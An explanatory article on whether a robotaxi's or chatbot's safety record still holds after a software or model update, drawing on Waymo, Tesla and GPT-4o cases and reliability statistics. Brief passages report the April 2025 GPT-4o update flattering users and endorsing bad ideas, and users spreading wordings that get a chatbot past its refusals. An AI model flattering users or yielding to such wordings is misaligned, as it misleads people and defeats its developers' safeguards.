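# How much a safety record counts after a software or model update

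## Why an update puts a safety record in question

Companies that offer robotaxis (driverless taxis) or chatbots to the public count the miles or conversations and whatever goes wrong in them, and present the results as evidence of safety. They also keep changing the software. A fleet may have driven 100 million miles but now be running a program released last week, and a regulator or insurer then has to judge how much the old miles count as evidence about the new program. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with aircraft and nuclear plants, and much of the reasoning about it comes from those fields.

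The driving system of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes how cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights would in some circumstances set off again before the bus had switched off the lights or folded back its stop arm. The recall applied to software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Those dates suggest, but do not prove, that one update introduced the fault.

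Waymo sent out another update to remove the fault. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, has since been looking into a school-bus incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar ones there. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had drawn no citations since March.

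On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI says it began withdrawing the update three days later. People had held a vast number of conversations with GPT-4o before the update, under the same product name, but none were with the version that drew the complaints. Waymo's first 100 million miles likewise came before the August release. Both cases raise the question of what the earlier record shows about the updated system.

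### Records, exposure and versions

A deployment record is the amount of real use, in miles driven or conversations held, and the failures observed during it. The amount of use is called the exposure. Dividing the failures by the exposure estimates the failure rate, the chance of a specified bad event per unit of exposure. A version is one fixed combination of software, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), settings and hardware, used for a stated period.

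A failure rate has to specify which event it counts. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and California barred the cars from its freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The company also maintained that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. This is consistent with the recall, because a fault can be serious enough for a recall without adding to the count of injuries.

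Exposure in driving is usually measured in miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, cites nearly 20 studies from the past decade that compare automated driving with a benchmark, and all of them use miles. The researchers acknowledge that the crash reports US regulators require don't include mileage. An outsider can count a company's reported crashes but can't calculate a crash rate unless the company also publishes its miles. As far as the researchers knew, only Waymo had done so.

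### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5 percent and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Reversing this gives what statisticians call the rule of three: after n miles with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence here means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies below the bound.

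The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show a rate no higher than this. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

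That is the lower limit, for cars that never kill anyone. Showing that a fleet is actually better than human drivers takes far more driving, and commoner events take far less:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
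| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

These are Kalra and Paddock's figures at 95 percent confidence. The last column also assumes that the fleet is 20 percent better and allows an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The benchmark also changes. Scanlon and colleagues give 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which would lower the 275 million miles to about 250 million.

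Fleets have grown since 2016. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years, but a single version would have to drive all of them. The software in the school-bus recall spanned eleven weeks, from August 20 to November 5, or 22 million miles at the same pace. Even if one release had run throughout and nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 13.6 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human rate of 2013. That mileage is useful for measuring crash rates, but to measure death rates a developer has little choice but to combine miles from several versions, so the argument over updates matters most for the worst events.

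### The constant-rate assumption

The 3/n rule requires p to have been the same in every mile of the record. Using the result to predict also requires p to stay the same in future use. Zhao and colleagues write that such models may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but that road-test programmes seldom meet that description because developers update the cars and move them to new places during testing.

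Suppose the old version drove n₁ miles at a true fatality rate p₁, and the new one drove n₂ miles at a rate p₂, all without a death. At the 95 percent level, this record rules out only pairs of rates for which p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ is more than 3. Take 275 million old miles and two million new ones, about a week of Waymo's driving. Pooled, they give an upper bound of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers. But if the old version's rate was near zero, the new one's could be as high as 150 deaths per 100 million miles, and there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no deaths. Before the new version has driven at all, n₂ is zero, so the old miles put no limit on p₂ unless some further argument ties the two rates together.

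The rate can also change when a fleet starts driving in a different area, even if the software stays the same. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of San Francisco in which a fleet's early test area had a lower baseline crash rate than the county. After the commercial launch, the driving moved into denser districts, and the baseline rose to more than 30 percent above the county's. A company that changes its software and its territory in the same month has two reasons to doubt the old rate, and may find it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

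Treating the crash rate as constant after an update can still be reasonable. Many designs include a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that stops the car, which can work without machine learning. If that subsystem largely determines how often the car crashes, and nobody alters it, retraining the rest may leave the overall rate roughly unchanged. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained driving system gets into different kinds of trouble and the monitor may not catch them as well. They know of an earlier study in which accident rates for autonomous vehicles appeared constant over time, but they decline to base the assumption on it. The school-bus fault gives some support to their caution. A car that drives past a stopped school bus breaks the law even if it doesn't come close to hitting anything, and a monitor that watches for collisions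 would presumably not react.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

The doubt about updates is older than the robotaxi. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and asked whether operation alone could ever show that software met them. Their answer was no. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, they derived the chance that it survives a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

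t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running another thousand without failing. For even odds on a billion hours, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing, which would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine.

Most models of the time assumed that every repair to a program was perfect, or averaged out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that for safety-critical software the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way they could see to gain confidence that a repair had not introduced a fault was to run the program for longer. The gains from repair also shrink over time, because the faults that cause frequent errors tend to be found and fixed first. In data from some large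 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair late in a program's life may therefore remove a fault that almost never caused an error and introduce a serious one.

A small change to software can have a large effect. Software lacks the continuity that often lets mechanical engineers assume a slightly thicker beam will behave much like the old one, and the two authors knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A developer's run of good results also provides limited assurance. If each use of a development method is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, then after n successes in n trials the expected chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates in a row, the expected chance that the next is bad is therefore one in twelve. An assessor with solid knowledge of the process could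 start from a stronger belief, but would have to justify it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that the basic message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though later writers often supposed they had. They said that what an assessor can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. In their view, this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and recognises a failure when one occurs.

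### Why the count is weaker for a chatbot

With a chatbot, recognising failures is harder than measuring exposure, but measuring exposure is also difficult. An analyst could count messages, conversations, users or hours. Scanlon and colleagues cite two tests that insurers apply to an exposure measure: it should be directly proportional to the expected loss, and it should be objective and easy to verify. Miles driven meet both tests fairly well. A developer can easily count conversations, but a request for a soup recipe and a long exchange with someone in despair each count as one, even though their expected harm is very different. The failure of interest may have been possible in relatively few of a billion conversations. For a claim about advice to suicidal users, the proper exposure measure is the number of conversations with suicidal users, which the developer has to estimate.

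The failure also needs a definition. It might be giving usable instructions for a weapon, stating a wrong drug dose or encouraging self-harm. Such failures are harder to count than crashes, which usually leave a damaged car and a sensor log. A wrong dose leaves a paragraph of text that the user may have believed, and any harm may come weeks later and have several causes. People may also disagree about whether a failure occurred. Some users of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o must have experienced its flattery as good service. Crash counts are incomplete too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures understate injuries by 25 percent and crashes by 60 percent, but an analyst can use that estimate to correct the counts.

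Under-reporting raises the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives for the failure rate. If only a fraction r of failures reaches the developer, n conversations without a report give an upper bound of 3/(rn). For example, if users report one failure in a thousand, a billion conversations with no reports would be compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, or about 3,000 unreported failures. The fraction r is usually a guess, and an update can change it, since a more persuasive model may give its users less reason to complain.

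Users also learn which requests a model refuses and how to word them so that it complies. Once somebody publishes a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it, so failures arrive in clusters. This violates the assumption that each unit of exposure is independent of the next. Other drivers may learn to take advantage of a cautious robotaxi, but they cannot copy the trick to every car in the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and that perceived reliability differs considerably from one user to another. A chatbot's environment consists mostly of its users, so a new model can change the failure rate both directly and by changing what people ask of it.

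### Linking the old version to the new

The old record still has some value after an update. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini imagines an owner who has driven a car for a long time without an accident and then installs an upgrade intended to make it safer. He writes that treating the car as having no experience at all "seems crazy", then immediately asks how much the experience proves.

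To decide how much the old record counts after an update, an assessor needs evidence about the change itself. A regression test checks whether the new version fails where the old one succeeded. Passing it is evidence about the situations the test includes, and much weaker evidence about others. The no-worse claim states that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old version's. If it is true, the upper bound on the failure rate calculated from the old version's miles also holds for the new version. If it is only probable, the assessor needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated degree of belief, to work out how much of the old record to count.

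## Find out which versions produced the record

Before comparing an old version with a new one, an assessor has to know which version did the driving. Suppose version v drove m_v miles and had f_v crashes, a rate of f_v / m_v. The rate that a company publishes for its whole record is an average of these rates, with each version weighted by its share of the total miles M:

pooled rate = Σ (m_v / M) × (f_v / m_v)

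A version that has only just come out has a tiny share of the miles, so its own rate hardly affects the average.

A developer can use its own logs to split the total by version, matching the software each car was running at each moment with the miles it drove and the time of each crash. The date alone doesn't show which version a car was running, because an update may spread through a fleet gradually, with two or more versions in use at once. The hardware has to match too. Outsiders don't have these logs and must work from what companies and regulators publish.

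### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its safety website divides this total by city: 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Anyone can download the miles for small map cells within each city and a list of crashes with the day of each one, but the downloads don't divide the miles by software version.

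The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Suppose a new release has driven 4 million miles, about a week's worth at the 2026 pace, and has injury crashes at ten times the old rate. Its rate would be 6.7 per million miles, considerably worse than the human drivers. But the combined rate for all versions would rise only from 0.67 to 0.76, still 80 percent below the human figure.

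Waymo gives several reasons for pooling its releases, including that smaller groups of miles give weaker statistics. This is plainly true of the worst crashes. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about 58 expected and three observed, which is too few to show much about any one release.

Waymo also points out that its mileage has grown so fast that most of it is recent. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and more than 60 percent of the record dates from after that. But those miles still cover about a year of updates. As precedent, the company cites studies of automatic emergency braking, which often group several manufacturers together. Such studies can show that the technology helps on average, but a buyer who wants to know whether one maker's brakes work needs that maker's results. Waymo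 accepts much the same distinction, since it treats the safety of a new release as a separate question and assesses it before release.

An outsider can use dates to work out partly which versions produced the record. Subtracting one cumulative mileage total from the next gives the miles driven in between, and dividing the crashes listed for that period by those miles gives a crash rate for each city and quarter. An analyst can compare these rates with any release dates that become public, such as those in a recall report. But a quarter may well include several releases, and the mileage doesn't show how quickly each one reached the cars.

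### An independent study, divided by year

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They used the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal rule on crashes involving automated driving. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, and further exclusions left 736. Many were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers read every account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

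They kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million, 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The study divides the result by city and year:

| Year | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.42 |
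| 2022 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 3.81 |
| 2023 | 9.12 | 16 | 1.75 | 4.09 |
| 2024 | 39.99 | 47 | 1.18 | 4.02 |

These figures don't identify the software version, and the year is a poor substitute. The fall from 1.75 to 1.18 may reflect better software, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the rate had been the same in both years, about 12 of the 63 crashes would have happened in 2023, and 16 did. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so Waymo's expansion into other cities is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

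Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found reductions of 64 and 55 percent, and they infer that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as the technology develops. Their evidence supports this for the versions combined, but it would not reveal a bad release that ran for a few weeks. They also describe the 68 percent reduction as applying to Waymo's "current state of technology", although their crash data end in December 2024. Waymo drove more than 80 percent of its miles through June 2026 after that date, including all the miles on the software in the school-bus recall.

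The researchers want regulators to require mileage reports by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They don't ask for mileage by software version. Monthly figures would still help, because an analyst could compare each month's crash rate with the known release dates.

Any comparison over time also has to allow for a change in the reporting rule. Until June 16, 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. From that date, the rule set a minimum level of property damage, closer to the one for police reports. An analyst comparing versions from before and after the change would see reported crashes fall even if the cars drove exactly as before.

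### Three labels for 648 crashes

The federal reports do identify the software version, at least in name. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used these labels in a model for pricing robotaxi insurance. The paper treats every software release as a sudden change in the risk that the insurer covers, and the model therefore has a term for the version:

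log λ = β₀ + x·β + α_city + γ_version + δ_city,version

λ is the expected number of crashes per million miles, β₀ sets the overall level, and x describes local conditions such as rain and the density of junctions. The terms α and γ raise or lower the rate for a particular city or version, and δ allows a version to do unusually well or badly in one city. When data are scarce, the model pulls these terms towards zero.

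Jang collected 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026: 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin. After merging variant spellings, Jang found only three version labels, which were Versions 9 and 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and Version 10 of the sixth generation. The fifth-generation Version 10 accounts for about 99 percent of the crashes, which leaves six or seven for the other two labels together.

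These labels are too broad to identify a release. Jang's period includes the weeks before the August 20 release, the eleven weeks covered by the school-bus recall, and several months after the repair. Almost every crash has the same label, so the labels can't distinguish software with the fault from software without it.

The mileage estimates are a bigger problem. Jang estimates that Waymo drove 116 million miles in the four cities during the period, by interpolating between the company's published totals. Jang then divides these miles according to each city's share of Waymo's total driving in the four cities up to December 2025. This gives too few miles to a city where the service is new and growing fast. Austin gets 7.29 million miles for the whole period and, as a result, the highest crash rate of the four, 10.15 per million miles. But Waymo's later figures imply that its cars drove about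 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true crash rate there was probably much lower.

The model also requires the miles driven by each version, which Waymo doesn't publish. The paper doesn't explain how it divided the 116 million miles among the three labels. Its estimates of the version term γ are 1.81 for the dominant label, −0.82 for Version 9 and −0.96 for the sixth generation. These are on a log scale, so the dominant version would have about 14 times as many crashes per mile as Version 9 and 16 times as many as the sixth generation.

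A difference that large between neighbouring versions is hard to believe. The estimates probably mostly reflect how many crashes carry each label. If the calculation gave the three labels similar numbers of miles, a label with about 640 crashes would look far more dangerous than one with three or four, however the cars drove. Jang acknowledges that the limited public data on versions make the δ terms weak, but maintains that the data identify γ. Without the miles for each version, there is little reason to accept that claim.

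The version term also seems to distort the paper's forecasts. For cities that Waymo might enter next, Jang gives median rates of 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston. The four existing cities averaged 5.59. The published formula for a new city leaves out γ, which has a value of 1.81. Omitting it divides the rate by about six, enough to explain most of the gap. An insurer who used the Boston figure would base premiums on a crash rate several times lower than the one Waymo's cars had elsewhere, and that difference probably comes from how the crash reports label the software.

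Jang also makes a simpler calculation, by city, with a standard insurance formula. It gives each city's own record a weight

Z = w / (w + K)

and the average across cities the remaining weight, 1 − Z. Here w is the city's mileage, and K is large when random variation within a city outweighs the real differences between cities. The weights run from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix. So even 47 million miles in Phoenix count for less than half of that city's estimate. This calculation avoids γ, but Jang measures the variation within each city from groups divided by version and quarter, so the missing mileage may affect it too.

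### Tesla's two billion supervised miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for Tesla's application to offer FSD in Europe, reports 1.91 billion miles driven with FSD in North America from January to October 2025. The safety record for those miles reflects both the driver and the software, because an alert driver can prevent a crash the software would have caused.

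The mileage and collision tables cover only cars with Tesla's fourth-generation computer, which removes one source of variation. They divide the miles by type of road and by quarter, but not by software version. Tesla says version 13 arrived at the end of 2024 and its European test cars moved from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025. The 2025 figures may therefore come mainly from various sub-versions of version 13, but readers can't confirm this from the tables.

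On urban collector roads, which carry traffic through towns, FSD's rate of major collisions fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the rate for manually driven Teslas hardly changed. Tesla suggests that software updates caused the drop. They may have, but FSD mileage also grew about 4.5 times between the two years, so the drivers and their routes probably changed too. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or when drivers choose to switch FSD on.

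The quarterly table doesn't show which version of FSD the cars were running, so a change in the collision rate can't be traced to a particular update. On local access roads, such as residential streets, FSD cars had 34 major collisions in 69.1 million miles from January to September 2025, or 0.49 per million. In October, the only month the table includes for the last quarter, they had 15 in 13.0 million miles, or 1.16 per million. The rate across all roads barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.21. With four types of road in the table, one will sometimes show a jump by chance, though a jump this large would be unusual. Version 14 appeared around then and could also explain the increase.

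Tesla does mention the mixing of versions when a result is unfavourable. On European local roads, its test cars needed automatic emergency braking 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for customers driving manually. Tesla attributes the imprecision of this figure partly to the small mileage and partly to the mixture of versions 13 and 14. That explanation is reasonable, but it applies equally to the European figures on other roads, where FSD did better than manual driving.

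### When the users change with the software

Tesla owners run a public tracker in which volunteers log their FSD drives by version. Its main measure is the average distance between critical disengagements, in which the driver takes over to avoid danger. That distance reached 9,300 miles of city driving for version 14.1, far above version 13, but fell steeply after version 14.2 came out.

Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, points out that the users had changed too. Tesla gave version 14.1 only to people in its early-access programme. It then released version 14.2 with a 30-day free trial to about 1.5 million cars. (If the early-access limit applied through October 2025, most of Tesla's driving that month was still on version 13, and version 14 is a poor explanation for the jump on local roads.)

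New users alone can produce a drop like this. Suppose experienced drivers have a critical disengagement every 4,000 miles, and newcomers, who are more nervous, have one every 1,000 miles with the same software. While only experienced drivers have the software, the tracker shows 4,000 miles per critical disengagement. Once newcomers drive half the miles, the figure falls by 60 percent, to 1,600.

Roth tested this explanation by excluding people who had logged fewer than 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, and Roth concluded that new users were not diluting the overall result. The test is weaker than it looks because it used the percentage of trouble-free drives, which had barely fallen, instead of the distance between disengagements, where the drop had appeared. Half a point can also be a large change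 when nearly all drives are trouble-free. If the share falls from 99.5 to 99 percent, the proportion of drives with a critical disengagement doubles. Someone on a free trial can also easily drive more than 50 miles, so the cutoff may not have excluded all the new users.

Comparing the same people before and after the update is a better test because it holds the users fixed. Among 387 volunteers, Roth found 17 with usable figures for both versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or stayed level. This suggests the newer software was no worse, but the sample is small, and the method leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagements on either version.

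Roth's preferred explanation is that the 9,300-mile figure came from too few drives. If it was based on a single disengagement, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1,700 miles to more than 360,000. Roth estimates the long-run value for version 14 at between 1,500 and 2,000 miles, so the fall may be largely due to a lucky early figure. The tracker also shows what looks like a real fault in version 14.3.2. Drivers, including experienced volunteers, took over more often for all reasons in that version, and the figures improved again in the next release.

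### How many miles one driving release collects

The tracker also shows roughly how often Tesla changes its software. Roth counts 93 sub-versions in about four years, or one every 16 days on average. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, released new software about twice a week around 2019. The Waymo recall described earlier covers eleven weeks from its first release to the repair, and Waymo may have issued other releases in between.

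Waymo's published totals rose from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, or about 50 million a quarter. (The later total includes Atlanta, and without that city the pace may be nearer 46 million.) At 50 million miles a quarter, or 3.85 million a week, the fleet needs about 71 weeks to drive the 275 million failure-free miles that would show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. The table applies the same pace to shorter release lives, and uses the 3/n rule to give the highest death rate that would remain plausible if nobody died:

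| Time one release stays in use | Miles at 3.85 million a week | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Half a week, as at Cruise around 2019 | 1.9 million | 156 |
| 16 days, Tesla's average interval | 8.8 million | 34 |
| 11 weeks, the span of the school-bus recall | 42 million | 7.1 |
| 71 weeks | 275 million | 1.09 |

Comparing injury crashes takes much less time. In 8.8 million miles, a release with Waymo's average record would have about six injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 33. The difference would be clear within 16 days. Human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so a release with none might be much safer, or the result might be chance.

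A larger fleet accumulates miles faster. At its 2025 pace, Tesla's FSD fleet covered 275 million miles in about 44 days. That is still nearly three times the average interval between sub-versions, although many cars may keep running an old sub-version after the next is released. Because a human was supervising, those miles can't show how often the software would kill someone if it drove alone.

### Chatbot names and snapshots

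Chatbot developers have also been replacing their main models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, with gaps of 97 and 29 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5 that year and its successor, Opus 4.5, 111 days later on November 24, with two smaller models in between.

A popular chatbot can build up an enormous number of conversations in a few months, but it is harder for an outsider to find out which model produced each one. Software companies that build on these models can often request a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed copy. For example, claude-opus-4-1-20250805 refers to the copy of Opus 4.1 dated August 5, 2025. A general name such as gpt-4o can refer to a different snapshot from one month to the next, so a researcher who records only that name may combine results from two models without realising it.

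People who use the chatbot's own app usually see only the product name, so a researcher has to go by a saved conversation's date to tell whether it came from, for example, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025. Even the date may not be enough, because one product can run several models at once. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, an automatic router sent some requests to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons for longer. Two people could ask the same question at the same moment and get answers from different models under the same name.

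A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but other parts of the version can still change. Developers put standing instructions ahead of the user's message, run separate filters that block some requests or answers, and connect the model to tools such as web search. Changing any of these can alter the failure rate. To keep a usable record, a developer would have to log the snapshot, instructions, filters and tools with each conversation. It is well placed to do so because the conversations pass through its own servers or those of a company it works with. In the United States, robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA with at least a rough version label, but chatbot developers have no comparable federal duty to report harmful answers.

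Developers also retire old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. Once a developer withdraws a snapshot completely, its record stops growing and outsiders can no longer test it. If nobody noted which snapshot produced a troubling answer, outsiders can't rerun the request on that snapshot to find out.

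## Decide whether to start from zero, carry over or discount

Before the new version has any test results, an assessor who knows which versions produced a record has to decide how much of it to count. A reset counts none of it. Carry-over counts all of it unless something about the change gives a reason not to. Discounting counts part of it, and the assessor has to justify how much. The choice matters most for rare events. In the earlier example of 275 million old miles and two million new ones, the upper bound on the death rate was 1.08 per 100 million miles with the old miles included and 150 without them.

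### The critics' case for a reset

Like Littlewood and Strigini, the critics argue that a small edit to software can have a very large effect. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the primary author of the autonomous vehicle safety standard UL 4600, makes this case with Kane and Black in *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019). They cite the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which they attribute to a typing error. They hold that "there is no such thing as a 'small' change to software", except possibly when engineers have analysed the change very rigorously. That analysis usually has to cover design documents as well as code. Counting the altered lines doesn't help, because one module may depend on many others.

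Retraining makes such an analysis harder. In a hand-written program, an engineer can often trace which functions use the one that changed. A neural network uses many of the same weights in very different situations, so training it on more construction zones may also alter the weights it uses to recognise cyclists. The effect on recognising cyclists may be tiny, but the developer has to test the car's behaviour to show this, because they can't point to an untouched part of the network as evidence.

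Koopman has repeated the warning about updates several times. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) wrote, "Every (weekly?) software update potentially invalidates previous experience." Koopman's essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that any change to equipment or operating area can also compromise "the predictive power of retrospective data analysis". In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) call adding up miles across software upgrades "problematic".

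Chambers (2016) went further, writing in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that changing one line of code "negates any previous claim of safety integrity proven in use". In the same discussion as Koopman, Chambers (2025) extended this to changing a single parameter in a neural network. He cited the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

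Koopman's wording is more cautious than this. He says an update "potentially" invalidates experience, so the experience may still be valid, and he has added up miles across updates. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress that robotaxi companies had driven one to three million miles each and would need another 97 million or more, without a death, before they might confirm that their cars were safer than human drivers. He counted the miles already driven, although the software was bound to change many times before the total reached 100 million. He seems to accept some carry-over if the developer can justify it.

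Chambers's rule is close to that of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard lets a developer use a good operating history, known as "proven in use" evidence, to support a safety claim. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the history must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so even a slightly different version doesn't qualify. ISO 26262, the related standard for road vehicles, also accepts a product that has a very high degree of commonality with the one in service, if the developer analyses the differences.

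The Mariner and Cloudflare failures show that a small change can be disastrous, but they don't show how often that happens, which an assessor needs to know when deciding how much of a record to count. A strict reset would also penalise repairs, because a company that found a dangerous fault could keep its record only by leaving the fault in place.

A reset is easier to defend as a starting point than as a final judgement. The developer usually knows far more about the change than the assessor does, and a reset makes the developer provide evidence about it. Koopman and colleagues criticise NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles for requesting a new safety assessment only after "significant" changes, which implicitly allowed small changes without one.

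### Road tests of Teslas on different software

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has also worked at NHTSA, has tested Teslas running different versions of their software. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) borrowed three 2018 Model 3s from private owners in North Carolina. In March 2020, one person drove all three cars in four situations with Tesla's driver-assistance features on. On a highway, the driver kept both hands off the wheel until the car asked for them. On a test track, the cars met a lane shift marked with traffic cones, drifted towards the edge of the road after a nudge of the wheel, and went round sharp curves with no lane markings.

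The researchers counted unsafe behaviour, including missing warnings, that would probably have led to an accident if the driver had been distracted:

| Test | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Lane shift with cones | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Drifting off the road | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Sharp curves | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Car 2 had the newest software and generally did worst. In all ten runs it failed to steer around the cones, while the other two cars avoided them every time. On the highway it swerved from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. Bauchwitz and Cummings conclude that the practice of updating cars remotely "needs to be revisited when safety-critical functionalities may be changed". They add that the fast development methods used for smartphones "likely cause significant problems in safety-critical systems".

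The tests don't establish that an update caused the trouble. Car 2 also had a different computer chip and all-wheel drive. Its latest update had arrived the evening before testing began, but under earlier versions the owner had noticed similar problems in the first hour or two after fast charging. Cars 1 and 3 apparently ran the same version on the track, yet Car 1 gave neither a warning nor steering help in three of ten drifts, and Car 3 gave neither in five of eight. Chance could easily produce that difference. The report's text and appendix also differ on which car ran which version in some tests.

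Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the software from differences between the cars. To measure the effect of an update, they would have needed to test the same car before and after installing it. Their results still show that cars of the same model and year can behave very differently, so an assessor has good reason to check both hardware and software before combining records. In *Deploying AI*, a slide presentation on lessons from self-driving cars, Cummings gives broader advice that doesn't depend on these tests: "Maintaining AI is just as important as creating AI."

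Another set of tests supports carrying a record over. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025), in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*, ran 148 tests on five cars over four calendar years. The cars approached stationary targets at 35 to 80 miles an hour, by day and by night. During those years Tesla switched from detecting obstacles with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors to using cameras alone. The collision warnings were still consistent across all tests and software versions.

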